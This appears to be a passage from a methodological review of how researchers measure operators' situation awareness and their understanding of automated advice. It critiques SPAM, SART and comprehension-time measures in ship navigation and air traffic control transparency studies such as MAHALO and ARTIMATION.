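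In her 2021 review, Endsley raises another problem with letting operators postpone questions. They accept questions when things are quiet, so SPAM mostly samples quiet moments. But operators are most likely to lose track of the plant when several alarms are sounding, which is also when they will keep a question waiting.

Questions about a recommendation have to go beyond what the panel shows. If the displays are on, asking "What does the adviser propose?" only tests whether the operator can read them. "What would it propose if the backup supply were already running?" is a better question, because the answer isn't on any screen. However, its answer time is harder to interpret, since an operator may answer slowly out of care.

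### SPAM in the control-room study

The control-room experiment used a version of SPAM that differed from this procedure. Amazu and colleagues report that participants answered questions by thinking aloud. The researchers averaged scores from 1 to 5 for monitoring, planning and intervention, and they list no answer times. They call the scores "participant ratings", and if participants rated themselves, the measure is closer to a self-rating than to a probe.

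The timing of the questions also differed between the groups. Most participants got them at around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but those with the adviser got them right after specific actions. Someone who has just changed the nitrogen flow may find it easy to answer questions about the tank, or may still be too busy to answer properly. Because the groups did not take the same test, the adviser group's lower score is weak evidence that they knew less.

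The group with the adviser may also have scored lower partly because they had fewer alarms, so less was happening for them to talk about. Participants who had more alarms tended to have higher SPAM scores.

### SPAM compared with SAGAT

Even when researchers follow the procedure, SPAM has a weaker record than SAGAT. Moens and colleagues report that in Endsley's review, SPAM's sensitivity was 64 percent and SAGAT's was 85.5 percent. Scores on both methods predicted performance. Six of 15 SPAM studies found that the method harmed performance or added to workload, while none of the 11 SAGAT studies did. If the two methods were equally intrusive, a split this uneven against SPAM would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

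A plausible reason for this result is that live questions give the operator a second job while the simulation is running. A freeze interrupts the work completely, but the operator has only one job between freezes. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, as expected if busy people answer slowly.

Endsley's stake in SAGAT is one reason for caution. Another is that a small study that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it. Moens and colleagues also mention a construction study in which SPAM was the less intrusive method. Still, experimenters who can pause their simulator should generally prefer SAGAT. SPAM is better where pausing is impossible, or where the aim is to measure how quickly people can get at information.

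### The SART formula

SART needs neither a simulator nor questions written for the job, which explains much of its popularity. After the task, operators rate ten items, usually from 1 to 7. Three items concern demand, meaning how much attention the situation called for. Four concern supply, meaning how much attention the operator had to give. The last three concern understanding. The overall score is

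SA = understanding − (demand − supply),

where each term is the sum of its items. With ratings from 1 to 7, it can run from −14 to 46.

The problem is that the bracket lowers the score when a situation is demanding, however well the operator understands it. Suppose the main nitrogen supply has failed and the pressure reading is dropping. One operator thinks the gauge is faulty and sees no need to do much. Another has worked out what happened, switched to the backup and is turning down the pump. They fill in the questionnaire as follows.

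| | Calm, wrong about the cause | Busy, right about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (instability, variability, complexity) | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| Supply (arousal, spare capacity, concentration, division of attention) | 4 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 19 | 6 + 2 + 6 + 6 = 20 |
| Understanding (quantity and quality of information, familiarity) | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 |
| SART score | 15 − (6 − 19) = 28 | 16 − (18 − 20) = 18 |

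The calm operator scores ten points higher, though asking him why the pressure is falling would show that he has misunderstood the emergency. His mistake raises his score because a plant with a faulty gauge seems much more stable than one with a failing tank. He could rate his own understanding at 5 out of 21 and still tie with the operator who is dealing with the problem.

This makes the SART result in the control-room study odd. The adviser lowered workload, and less demand should raise SART scores. The scores fell, so the ratings for supply or understanding must have dropped by more than enough to offset this, unless the calculation is wrong. It may be, because the preprint gives the formula as "demand − supply", with no separate term for understanding. This is probably a misprint, since a footnote correctly defines understanding as the sum of the last three items. But if Abbas and colleagues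 used the formula as printed, a lower score would mean that the adviser left people with attention to spare, and would not measure what they understood. The preprint doesn't report the three parts separately, but the data are public, so other researchers could check.

### Why self-ratings and probes disagree

Endsley's 2020 review compared SART with the probe methods across many fields. As Moens and colleagues summarise it, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, though a few found moderate correlations. If the methods measured the same thing, people who scored high on one would usually score high on the other. The exceptions include a study of train driving, in which a self-rating designed for quiet, uneventful work agreed with SAGAT.

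Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. Operators who have missed something generally don't know it, so they have no reason to lower their rating. One study supports this, using a test that recorded both whether answers were right and how sure people were of them. People with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate.

SART scores partly reflect workload, and in some studies they correlate with NASA-TLX scores. In ratings by licensed control room operators, SART's demand and supply items grouped statistically with NASA-TLX's items on mental demand, time pressure and effort, while the understanding items formed a separate group. This suggests that the understanding items are the part of SART worth keeping, though they still measure only what people believe about their own understanding.

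Operators also rate themselves after the scenario, when they know how it turned out. They may overrate how well informed they were if they saved the plant by luck, or underrate it if they lost the plant through bad luck. Each rating covers a whole scenario, including any half-minute when the operator was confused, while a probe covers a single moment.

The disagreement alone does not prove that SART is the faulty measure. Unreliable probes would also produce low correlations, and there is only limited evidence that SAGAT scores are repeatable. But probe answers can be checked against the simulator's record, which shows, for example, whether a gauge that an operator is sure is broken is actually working.

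### Studies that use SART alone

Some studies still use SART as their only measure of awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), for example, 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a self-driving car or an autonomous drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They followed the scene on camera views, through a vest that vibrated on the side the danger was coming from, or with both. After each trial they filled in SART, with ratings out of 10, and NASA-TLX.

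The average SART score with the camera views alone was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. Wang and colleagues report the score's three parts separately, which many studies don't, so readers can work out where the difference comes from.

| Part of SART (average per item) | Car | Drone | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, 3 items | 3.90 | 5.76 | −5.6 |
| Supply, 4 items | 4.50 | 5.09 | +2.4 |
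| Understanding, 3 items | 4.99 | 4.30 | −2.1 |

The higher demand ratings can account for the whole drop of 5.3 points. Understanding fell, but people reported paying more attention, and these changes roughly cancel out. The finding that awareness was lower with the drone therefore mostly means that people found the drone harder to monitor. It was harder, because attacks could come from 14 directions instead of eight, spread over three altitudes.

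Surprisingly, people's SART scores were higher with the vest alone, when the screens were off, than with the screens alone, by 2.4 points for the car and 5.5 for the drone. About 60 percent of the gain with the drone came from lower demand ratings. Averaged over car and drone, ratings of understanding were not significantly higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone (p = 0.09), but they were with the vest and screens together (p = 0.009). The situation may have seemed simpler to people using only the vest because they could not see it.

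The demand ratings correlated positively with NASA-TLX scores in all six combinations of vehicle and display (0.55 to 0.90). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that awareness and workload draw on the same limited attention. It could equally mean that the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

Results like these can support claims about how people feel. Participants found the drone harder, and the vest made them feel better informed but no busier. That is useful to a designer, because operators who feel lost may stop using a system. However, these results do not support the paper's conclusion that vibration alone "is sufficient for hazard awareness".

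Wang and colleagues chose SART partly because freezing such short trials would have disrupted them. But they didn't need a freeze to test what participants knew, because in every trial, before the questionnaires, participants said aloud how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, and the experimenters knew the right answers. The paper does not report how often the participants were right.

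## Timing how long understanding takes: ship navigators and a collision-avoidance system

A navigator may understand a proposed turn too late to decide on it. If she has 30 seconds to accept or reject the turn but needs 40 to see why the system chose it, a correct answer to a later probe won't reveal the delay. SPAM times people's answers from when a question is asked, whereas time to comprehend runs from when the recommendation appears until the operator reports having understood it.

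Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) used this measure with 34 ship navigators, alongside measures of situation awareness and workload, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. The experiment was the last part of Koen van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), which examines how much an automatic collision-avoidance system should show the person supervising it. Van de Merwe works at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships.

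### What the navigators saw

The navigators had to interpret what the system displayed about its own decisions. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency.

In their 2023 design paper for the experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues called a situation simple if the ship could turn in any direction, and complex if something, such as a buoy or another vessel, ruled out some manoeuvres. The ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time, and nothing on board broke down. Such situations test whether people understand a system that is working properly, but not whether they would notice one that isn't.

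The design paper sorts the information on the radar screen into three kinds. The questions in the last column are illustrative probes for each kind.

| Information | On the screen | A possible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and planned actions | "GW" for give way, the planned track, the current and next course and speed | What will the ship do next? |
| Reasoning | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, labels such as "HO" for head-on, a marker showing where the ship has room to manoeuvre | Why turn to starboard and not to port? |
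| Input parameters | A green circle around every ship the system has detected, ship types, the state of the sensors | Has the system detected the fishing boat? |

The 2023 design added these kinds in three layers, while the experiment's four levels varied both the amount and type of information.

The team decided what to display through a goal-directed task analysis, the same kind of analysis that produces SAGAT questions, for which Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators. The team then showed draft screens to two licensed navigators, who thought aloud as they interpreted them. The navigators had to describe how the system would solve the conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. That instruction is worth copying in any test of this kind, because an experienced navigator can nearly always explain a good turn, but the explanation may have nothing to do with why the software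 chose it.

### Better understanding, but slower

SA improved as the screens showed more, and workload did not rise. Complex traffic lowered SA, raised workload and slowed comprehension, whatever the level of transparency. The exception was level 2, here meaning comprehension of the system's reasoning, where transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity.

This exception makes sense. In a complex situation, such as when a buoy blocks the usual turn to starboard, the system may slow down or do something else that a navigator would not expect, and the reason is hard to guess from the traffic alone. A marker showing that there is no room to starboard explains the action. In open water, the navigator could have guessed the reason without the marker.

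Part of the gain may come only from reading the display, though. It is easier to answer which ships the system took into account when the display has coloured them red and orange. Asking what the system would propose without the buoy would test more than reading.

Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the screen also showed its reasoning. The decisions themselves were no harder to read, so the reasoning must have delayed people in some other way. Perhaps they had to search a fuller screen for the same facts, in which case the delay had no benefit. Or perhaps they checked the reasons before saying they had understood, as a supervisor should. The second explanation would be more likely if the slower navigators also did better on questions about the reasoning.

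Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about using such displays when time is short. How much the delay matters depends on how early the system makes its suggestions. A few more seconds of reading might matter to an officer with half a minute, but would have made no difference in the trials by Aylward and colleagues, where the suggestions came at least 20 minutes before the closest approach.

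*Public defense* (2024), the University of South-Eastern Norway's announcement of the thesis defence, draws the stronger conclusion that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene. The experiment is weak evidence for that because its participants interpreted screens, and someone who interprets a screen correctly may still not step in when the system is wrong.

In a second ship study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025), Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, including van de Merwe, designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations to show what a collision-avoidance system was doing. They tested the layers with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator and measured situation awareness with SAGAT. The layers did not improve awareness evenly across its three levels. Participants most liked the layers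 that supported level 3, anticipating what will happen next, but their preference does not show that these layers helped them.

Madsen and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Perhaps a screen that shows how the system's plan will unfold makes it easy to let the plan run. If so, a display could raise probe scores while making operators less likely to act on what they know.

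More information can also confuse people. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* describes a test of six levels of transparency on 40 non-experts, who had to understand how an algorithm finds a route. With more transparency, they understood the details more correctly and were more confident. But some levels confused them, especially when the algorithm did something unexpected, which is when an operator most needs the explanation.

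### Why a time needs a score

The main weakness of time to comprehend as a measure is that the operator decides when the timing stops. An officer who presses "understood" after three seconds may be quick, careless or mistaken. The experimenter therefore has to blank the screen as soon as the officer presses the button and ask what the system proposed and why. If the screen stays on, the officer can press early and finish reading while answering.

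Response time also depends on how careful people choose to be. In the drift-diffusion model, a widely used model of quick choices, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, then responds. A closer boundary makes answers faster but less accurate. The same officer can therefore respond faster to the same screen if the instructions stress speed. A difference in time between two screens may come from how hard they are to understand, how cautious the officers were, or both.

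Suppose that officers take 12 seconds on average to understand a proposal on a screen that shows reasons, and answer 90 percent of probes correctly. On a screen without reasons, they take 8 seconds and answer 55 percent correctly. Judged on time alone, the screen without reasons is better by a third. A common way to combine the two figures is to divide the mean time for correct answers by the proportion correct. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, calls the result the inverse efficiency score. A lower score is better. In the last two rows of the table, accuracy is first corrected for guessing with the formula given earlier for SAGAT.

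| | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 12 s | 8 s |
| Proportion correct | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Time divided by proportion correct | 13.3 s | 14.5 s |
| Same, corrected for guessing among four options | 13.8 s | 20.0 s |
| Same, corrected for guessing between two options | 15.0 s | 80.0 s |

The ratio reverses the result, putting the screen with reasons slightly ahead. The screens would tie if the officers without reasons had answered 60 percent correctly instead of 55, and with 60 answers, the standard error of their score is about 6 points. The size of the gap also depends on how many answer options each question had. With two options, 55 percent is barely better than guessing, and correcting for guessing makes the screen without reasons look very poor.

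A worse fault of the uncorrected ratio is that it is meaningless when accuracy is near chance. An officer who guesses among four options after one second scores 1/0.25, or 4 seconds, which is better than the score of everyone who tried to understand the proposal.

It also counts doubling the time exactly as much as halving the accuracy. That weighting is wrong for a ship's bridge. With 30 seconds available, the officer has time for four more seconds of reading, but a misunderstanding may make the ship hit the fishing boat.

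Many researchers use such scores to try to cancel out differences in caution. Vandierendonck shows that the ratio does this only if time and accuracy change by the same factor. In simulations based on the drift-diffusion model, this score and the other combined scores all shifted when the simulated people favoured speed or accuracy. Townsend and Ashby, who introduced the ratio, warned against using it when people might be trading speed against accuracy. In practice, the ratio may also mostly measure time. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* reports that, in experiments on number sense, it followed response time much more closely than accuracy.

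Vandierendonck recommends mixing the conditions at random, so that any change in caution affects all of them equally. This helps if each navigator sees all the screens in shuffled order, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because navigators can tell at a glance which screen they have, and a crowded one may make them more careful. The simplest solution is to report time and accuracy separately and add the share of proposals that people understood correctly before the deadline. If all the officers in the example finished within 30 seconds, that share is 90 percent with reasons and 55 percent without.

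### Understanding, deciding and taking over

Time to comprehend is easy to confuse with two other times that matter in the same half-minute.

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | How it can be short for a bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comprehend | The proposal appears | The operator reports having understood it | The operator stops reading too early |
| Time to decide | The proposal appears | The operator accepts or rejects it | The operator accepts without reading |
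| Time to take over | The operator has to act in place of the system | The operator has the ship under proper control | The operator turns the ship before checking the traffic |

An officer can decide on a proposal without understanding it. One who always accepts can decide in two seconds, while another may understand the proposal in ten seconds and then spend a minute calling the ferry on the radio before deciding. The time needed to take over also depends on the ship, since a large one keeps moving along its old course for some time after the officer changes the helm. An officer who needs 12 seconds to understand a proposal, 5 to reject it and 15 to set up a different turn has used 32 seconds and is too late, although each step seems quick.

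In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), navigators' understanding of the recommendations clearly did not match their acceptance of them. The system adds up penalties for each candidate manoeuvre, such as those for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departures from the planned course and speed, and proposes the candidate with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it compares the proposal with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. For each comparison, it finds the penalty that the proposal reduces most and states that advantage in a sentence, for example that the alternative would pass closer to the other ship. The navigator reads one reason per comparison instead of the whole calculation, which might reduce the extra reading time that van de Merwe and colleagues found.

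Four experienced officers watched four encounters on video and accepted or declined the system's proposal for each. All four accepted the proposals in the first two encounters, which each involved a single other vessel. In the third, with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one of the regulations. Their refusals do not suggest that they had misunderstood the proposal, so an experimenter who counted acceptance as a sign of understanding would have scored them wrongly.

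The officers could pause and rewind the videos, so the study produced no useful timing data. They rated the explanations as helpful for understanding the system, but the study did not test whether they had understood it and had no condition without explanations. They were less positive about the explanations' effect on their ability to react quickly. Jose and colleagues take this as a sign of extra workload, although the question was about reaction speed. One officer had ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the chart was enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Both may be right, and timing officers on simple and complex encounters, with and without explanations, could test this.

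### An aid that showed its confidence

Timing and probes both assess the operator's knowledge. Many experiments on transparency instead measure compliance, meaning how often people follow the aid. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested whether people use an imperfect aid more wisely when it shows its confidence level. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report the same experiment at greater length.

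The participants were 56 psychology students working online. Each steered one ship past another on a simple display. In each of 40 encounters, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The recommendation came after 16 seconds, and the student had 8 seconds to pause the scene and choose a manoeuvre. Of the 32 recommendations to turn, 8 were in the wrong direction. Half of the students also saw a percentage showing Caskade's confidence in each recommendation.

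| Recommendations to turn | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All: followed | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Correct ones: followed | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Wrong ones: followed | 51.3% | 60.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For all recommendations together, a Bayesian test found the data about three times as likely if the confidence figure had no effect than if it had one. For the wrong recommendations the ratio was only about two to one, so it is unclear whether the figure helped, harmed or did nothing. If anything, the students who saw it were worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice was 16 points, compared with 23 for the others.

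One reason may be that the confidence figures were not very informative. Pharmer and colleagues divided the encounters by difficulty and made the aid less reliable on the harder ones. On the easy encounters, the aid displayed 75 to 80 percent confidence and was always right. On the hardest, it displayed 65 to 69 percent and was right about 59 percent of the time. The displayed confidence therefore fell by about ten points while the aid's accuracy fell by about 40. The students as a whole did follow the aid less on hard encounters (64 percent) than on easy ones (81 percent), perhaps because they had learned when to doubt it from the score they saw after each encounter.

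Surprisingly, students who overruled the aid when it was wrong passed closer to the other ship, at an average of about 21 pixels, than those who followed it, who passed at 56 to 58. Caskade scored each turn on a combination of distance, efficiency and compliance with the regulations, so its "wrong" turns may have been wrong mainly on the last two. An experimenter who counts how often people catch a planted error has to check that catching it leaves them better off.

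Telling people beforehand how the aid worked looked more promising. In a separate experiment, 72 students were told that Caskade took the collision regulations into account. They followed 61 percent of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against the rule they had learned of turning right to pass behind, compared with 48 percent in an earlier study with an aid that ignored the regulations. But both the algorithm and the instructions had changed, so it is unclear whether the explanation caused the rise.

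Neither experiment included questions about what the students had understood. A student who followed the aid at 68 percent confidence might have judged it worth the risk, or might not have noticed the number. A question such as "How many of ten recommendations like this one will be wrong?" would have distinguished these cases. The trust questionnaire could not, and trust predicted even behaviour imperfectly. Its correlation with compliance was 0.45 in the experiment with instructions and between 0.59 and 0.67 in the one with confidence figures.

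### What transparency does in other studies

Many of these displays go back to a scheme that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model (SAT). It sorts what a system should show into three levels that parallel Endsley's:

- Level 1 is the system's present state, goals and plan.
- Level 2 is its reasoning.
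- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, with its uncertainty.

A display for a robot that follows a squad of soldiers might show the robot's remaining resources at level 1, its priorities at level 2, and the effect of its plan on future resources at level 3. By contrast, Van de Merwe's screens start from the system's decision.

The parallel with Endsley's levels can mislead because Chen's levels describe what a screen shows, while Endsley's describe what a person knows. A navigator can look at a level 3 display and still be unable to predict anything, so researchers still have to ask navigators questions to find out what they understand. Showing the reasons for a turn can also improve knowledge at another level, for instance by helping the navigator predict what the system will do when the ferry slows down.

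*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe's review, covers 17 experiments selected from 1,575 search results. Eight of them used Chen's model. Nine measured situation awareness (SA), and each found an improvement or no effect. This is mildly encouraging, but those nine used different instruments, including SART, and sample sizes across the 17 ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the job. The later ship study, which tested 34 navigators, is unusual in this respect.

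The kind of information a display adds seems to matter more than the amount. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators, SART scores did not improve when the automation reported only which equipment had failed. They improved in a second experiment, where spoken messages also gave the reason. In a third, operators got separate screens showing the activities of an automatic system that ran the whole plant. Their awareness, which was not measured with SART this time, did not improve. They also detected fewer deviations in the process, probably because they had two things to watch.

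Six experiments in the review are closest to the officer's situation, because participants had to judge proposals. Greater transparency generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and it did not raise workload. Of the four experiments that the review compares on speed, one found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. This could be because reasons take time to read but save time in checking. Only one of the six measured SA, and it found an improvement with SAGAT but not with SART.

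## Questionnaires and debriefs: air traffic controllers and AI advisories

The easiest way to find out whether people understand a recommendation is to ask them, on a rating scale or in an interview afterwards. Two projects funded by SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management, used both methods with air traffic controllers. MAHALO compared advice that resembled the controller's own solutions with advice that did not, and ARTIMATION compared three ways of presenting a solution. Controllers in neither project reported understanding the advice better when the display explained more.

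The controllers handled aircraft at cruising altitude, which must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to break this rule, the controller resolves the conflict by giving one or both a new heading or altitude. In the experiments, software proposed the solution.

### MAHALO: advice modelled on the controller

An earlier project, MUFASA, gave 16 controllers proposals that appeared to come from software, but some were disguised replays of the controllers' own past solutions. The controllers accepted the replays more often than other proposals, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. MAHALO's researchers wanted to know whether software should imitate controllers in this way or explain itself, and how imitation and explanation interact.

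*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports two simulations, one in Italy and one in Sweden. Publications from the MAHALO project give the number of controllers as 34, 35 or 36. The main results cover 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after the researchers dropped two with faulty data.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six traffic scenes repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a software agent that handled the routine traffic and advised a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict. There were 18 short runs, using two of the earlier scenes. The advice came from one of three models:

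- a personal model, based on the controller's own solutions in the first session;
- a group model, which learned from the solutions of many controllers;
- an optimised model, which ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep the aircraft apart with little detour.

The display also had three versions. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The next added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict. The fullest also gave a written reason, including the target separation (the distance between the two aircraft at their closest).

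The simulator logged how long controllers took to respond, how far they changed the intended separation, and what they did with the advice. They could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only controllers in Sweden could reject the advice and deal with the other aircraft, so the logs could not record when an Italian controller would have turned the other aircraft.

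The simulator then paused for three ratings. Controllers rated their agreement with the advice from 0 to 100. They also rated two statements from 1 to 6, "The system solved the conflict the same way I would have" and "I can understand why the system suggested that solution". At the end of each run, they rated their workload. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, also describes a 13-item questionnaire after the session on matters such as trust and perceived safety. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* reports that the team also recorded eye movements in Sweden, but gaze is not among the seven measures in the main results.

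### What matching changed

The type of model affected agreement in three of the four combinations of country and scene, but in a different way each time.

| | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scene A | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, scene B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scene A | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, scene B | Personal, group | Optimised |

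Controllers' use of the advice followed the same pattern. In Italy's scene A, they changed the intended separation by an average of 0.5 nautical miles when the advice came from the optimised model and by 1.6 when it came from the personal one. In Sweden's scene A, the averages were 2.0 and 0.7 nautical miles, respectively.

One reason is that the personal advice was not closely tailored to each controller. Each personal model relied on six solutions to a scene, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. In scene A in Italy, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and left seven or eight miles between the aircraft, and in Sweden it came later and left more than ten.

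Westin and colleagues therefore also split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised model's target. The closer group generally responded better. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and scene gave 84 possible comparisons between the groups, of which about four would reach p = 0.05 by chance. Eleven did, and ten of those favoured the closer group. Many of the measures overlap, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that separation is a large part of what controllers mean by a solution like their own.

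### Why explanations did not raise acceptance

The display had no significant main effect on any measure, though responses tended to be worse with fuller displays. Westin and colleagues think the explanations made disagreements visible. A controller who normally leaves seven miles between aircraft may accept a recommendation drawn as a line on the radar, but she is less likely to accept it once the text shows that the system aims for ten.

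In Italy's scene B, with the written reason on the screen, controllers in the closer group typically kept the advised separation, while those in the other group typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. The second group had probably read the explanation and acted on it, but an experimenter who expected explanations to raise acceptance would have counted this as a failure. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary on the European Commission's research website, makes the same point with a thought experiment. If the software gave poor advice, a good explanation ought to make controllers accept it less.

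The ratings of understanding are harder to interpret. In Sweden's scene B, about three-quarters of the ratings for personal advice were 5 or 6 out of 6, even when the display showed only a line. A line gives no reason for the turn, so the controllers must have supplied one themselves. They may have guessed the system's reason correctly, but a high rating doesn't show whether they did.

### Right or strange, understood or not

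MAHALO's researchers sorted advice into four kinds, by whether it matches what the controller would do and whether the controller understands it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) name each kind in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. The illustrative examples here involve software that proposes turning one of two converging aircraft.

| | Controller does not understand why | Controller understands why |
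|---|---|---|
| Advice seems strange | "Stupid AI": she would have turned the other aircraft and can't see what the system is trying to do. | "Peculiar AI": she sees that it wants ten miles between them, thinks seven is enough and reduces the turn. |
| Advice seems right | "Confusing AI": she would have made the same turn, but doesn't know that the system has ignored a third aircraft. | "Perfect AI": she would have made the same turn and knows which aircraft the system took into account. |

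In this table, acceptance varies mostly by row and understanding varies by column. A controller will probably accept the advice in both cells of the bottom row, so her acceptance does not show whether she knows about the third aircraft. The controller who understands the system best may be the one who changes its advice, as in the top right cell. Bonelli and colleagues point out that time pressure can make a controller accept advice she disagrees with, so acceptance does not reliably identify even the row.

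Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from the MAHALO results that the benefits were highest in the "Confusing AI" cell, and that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing. That may be true of controllers' comfort, but "the right thing" here means what the controller would have done, and the design included no deliberately faulty advice. A controller who accepts familiar-looking turns without knowing their basis has no warning when the software is missing an aircraft. The project's guidelines recommend explanations where the system and the controller disagree, but this doesn't cover cases where they agree and are both wrong.

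Controllers may be less likely to want an explanation when an AI's advice matches their own assessment. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, after interviewing eight licensed controllers about a hypothetical AI system that had proposed a solution to a conflict in a busy sector. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. When a controller agrees with the advice, an experimenter can test understanding with a what-if question, which the controller can't answer just by agreeing.

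### ARTIMATION: a solution, a heat map and a story

ARTIMATION's software used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best, and alters and recombines them over many rounds. It scored each candidate on how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three ways of presenting the winner:

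- The "black box" showed only the solution, with the new routes, the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added the other routes that the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest moment at which the controller could still act.

Twenty-one people took part, probably 11 experts and 10 students, as reported in the methods section and the project's later publications. The abstract reverses the two numbers. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers working in research or training. The students were about to finish their training.

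In each test, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew their own solution, said whether they agreed with the proposed one, and rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand", easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Same, hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
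| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Same, hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations made the solution seem harder to understand and barely changed people's sense of why the algorithm had chosen it. As in MAHALO, people rated their understanding of the reasons as highly with a display that gave none as with displays that gave them. Every average in the table is a multiple of one-ninth, so the averages probably come from nine people, not all 21. Across the whole sample, with the two statements merged, people rated the solution alone as significantly easier to understand than the storyboard (p = 0.030).

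Students rated their understanding higher than experts did (p = 0.018), and they also reported more trust and a greater gain in situation awareness. Trainees are unlikely to understand a conflict-solving algorithm better than their instructors. In the interviews, experts judged each proposal against their own solution, which they assumed to be better, while students gave the two equal weight. The students may therefore have given higher ratings only because they were less critical.

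The drawings could have helped to settle this, but the published statistics cover only the ratings and brain recordings. Even if a drawing matches the proposal, the participant may already have had the same idea. Asking participants for one drawing before they see the proposal and another afterwards would show which of them it had influenced.

### What the brain recordings add

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared the heat map with the solution alone, using EEG recordings from the same 21 people. Their workload index divides theta-wave activity at the front of the head, which rises with mental effort, by alpha-wave activity further back, which falls. The index was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034) for both experts and students. The type of display accounted for about a fifth of the variation within people but less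 than 2 percent of the total variation, because people differed so much from each other.

Lower effort does not necessarily mean better understanding, because a controller may work less hard either after seeing the safe headings at once or after giving up on analysing the picture. The interviews slightly support the second explanation, since experts complained that the heat map took longer to work through and cluttered the screen.

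Cartocci and colleagues also report that the heat map made people more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). Using the same two questionnaire items, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface, Hurter and colleagues found that people rated the solution alone as more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033). The test that Cartocci and colleagues used gives the same result whichever display scored higher, so one of the two papers may have the direction wrong. In the final interviews, all 11 experts preferred the solution alone. When the ten students were asked which tool they would use in future, six chose the solution alone, three the heat map and one the storyboard. These answers make the earlier paper, by Hurter and colleagues, easier to believe.

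### Rating scales for explanations

Researchers outside aviation often use questionnaires by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which ask users how good they find an explanation. Hoffman's group treats users' satisfaction and their mental models, meaning what they believe about how the system works, as separate things to measure. Experimenters who use only the satisfaction part don't measure users' mental models.

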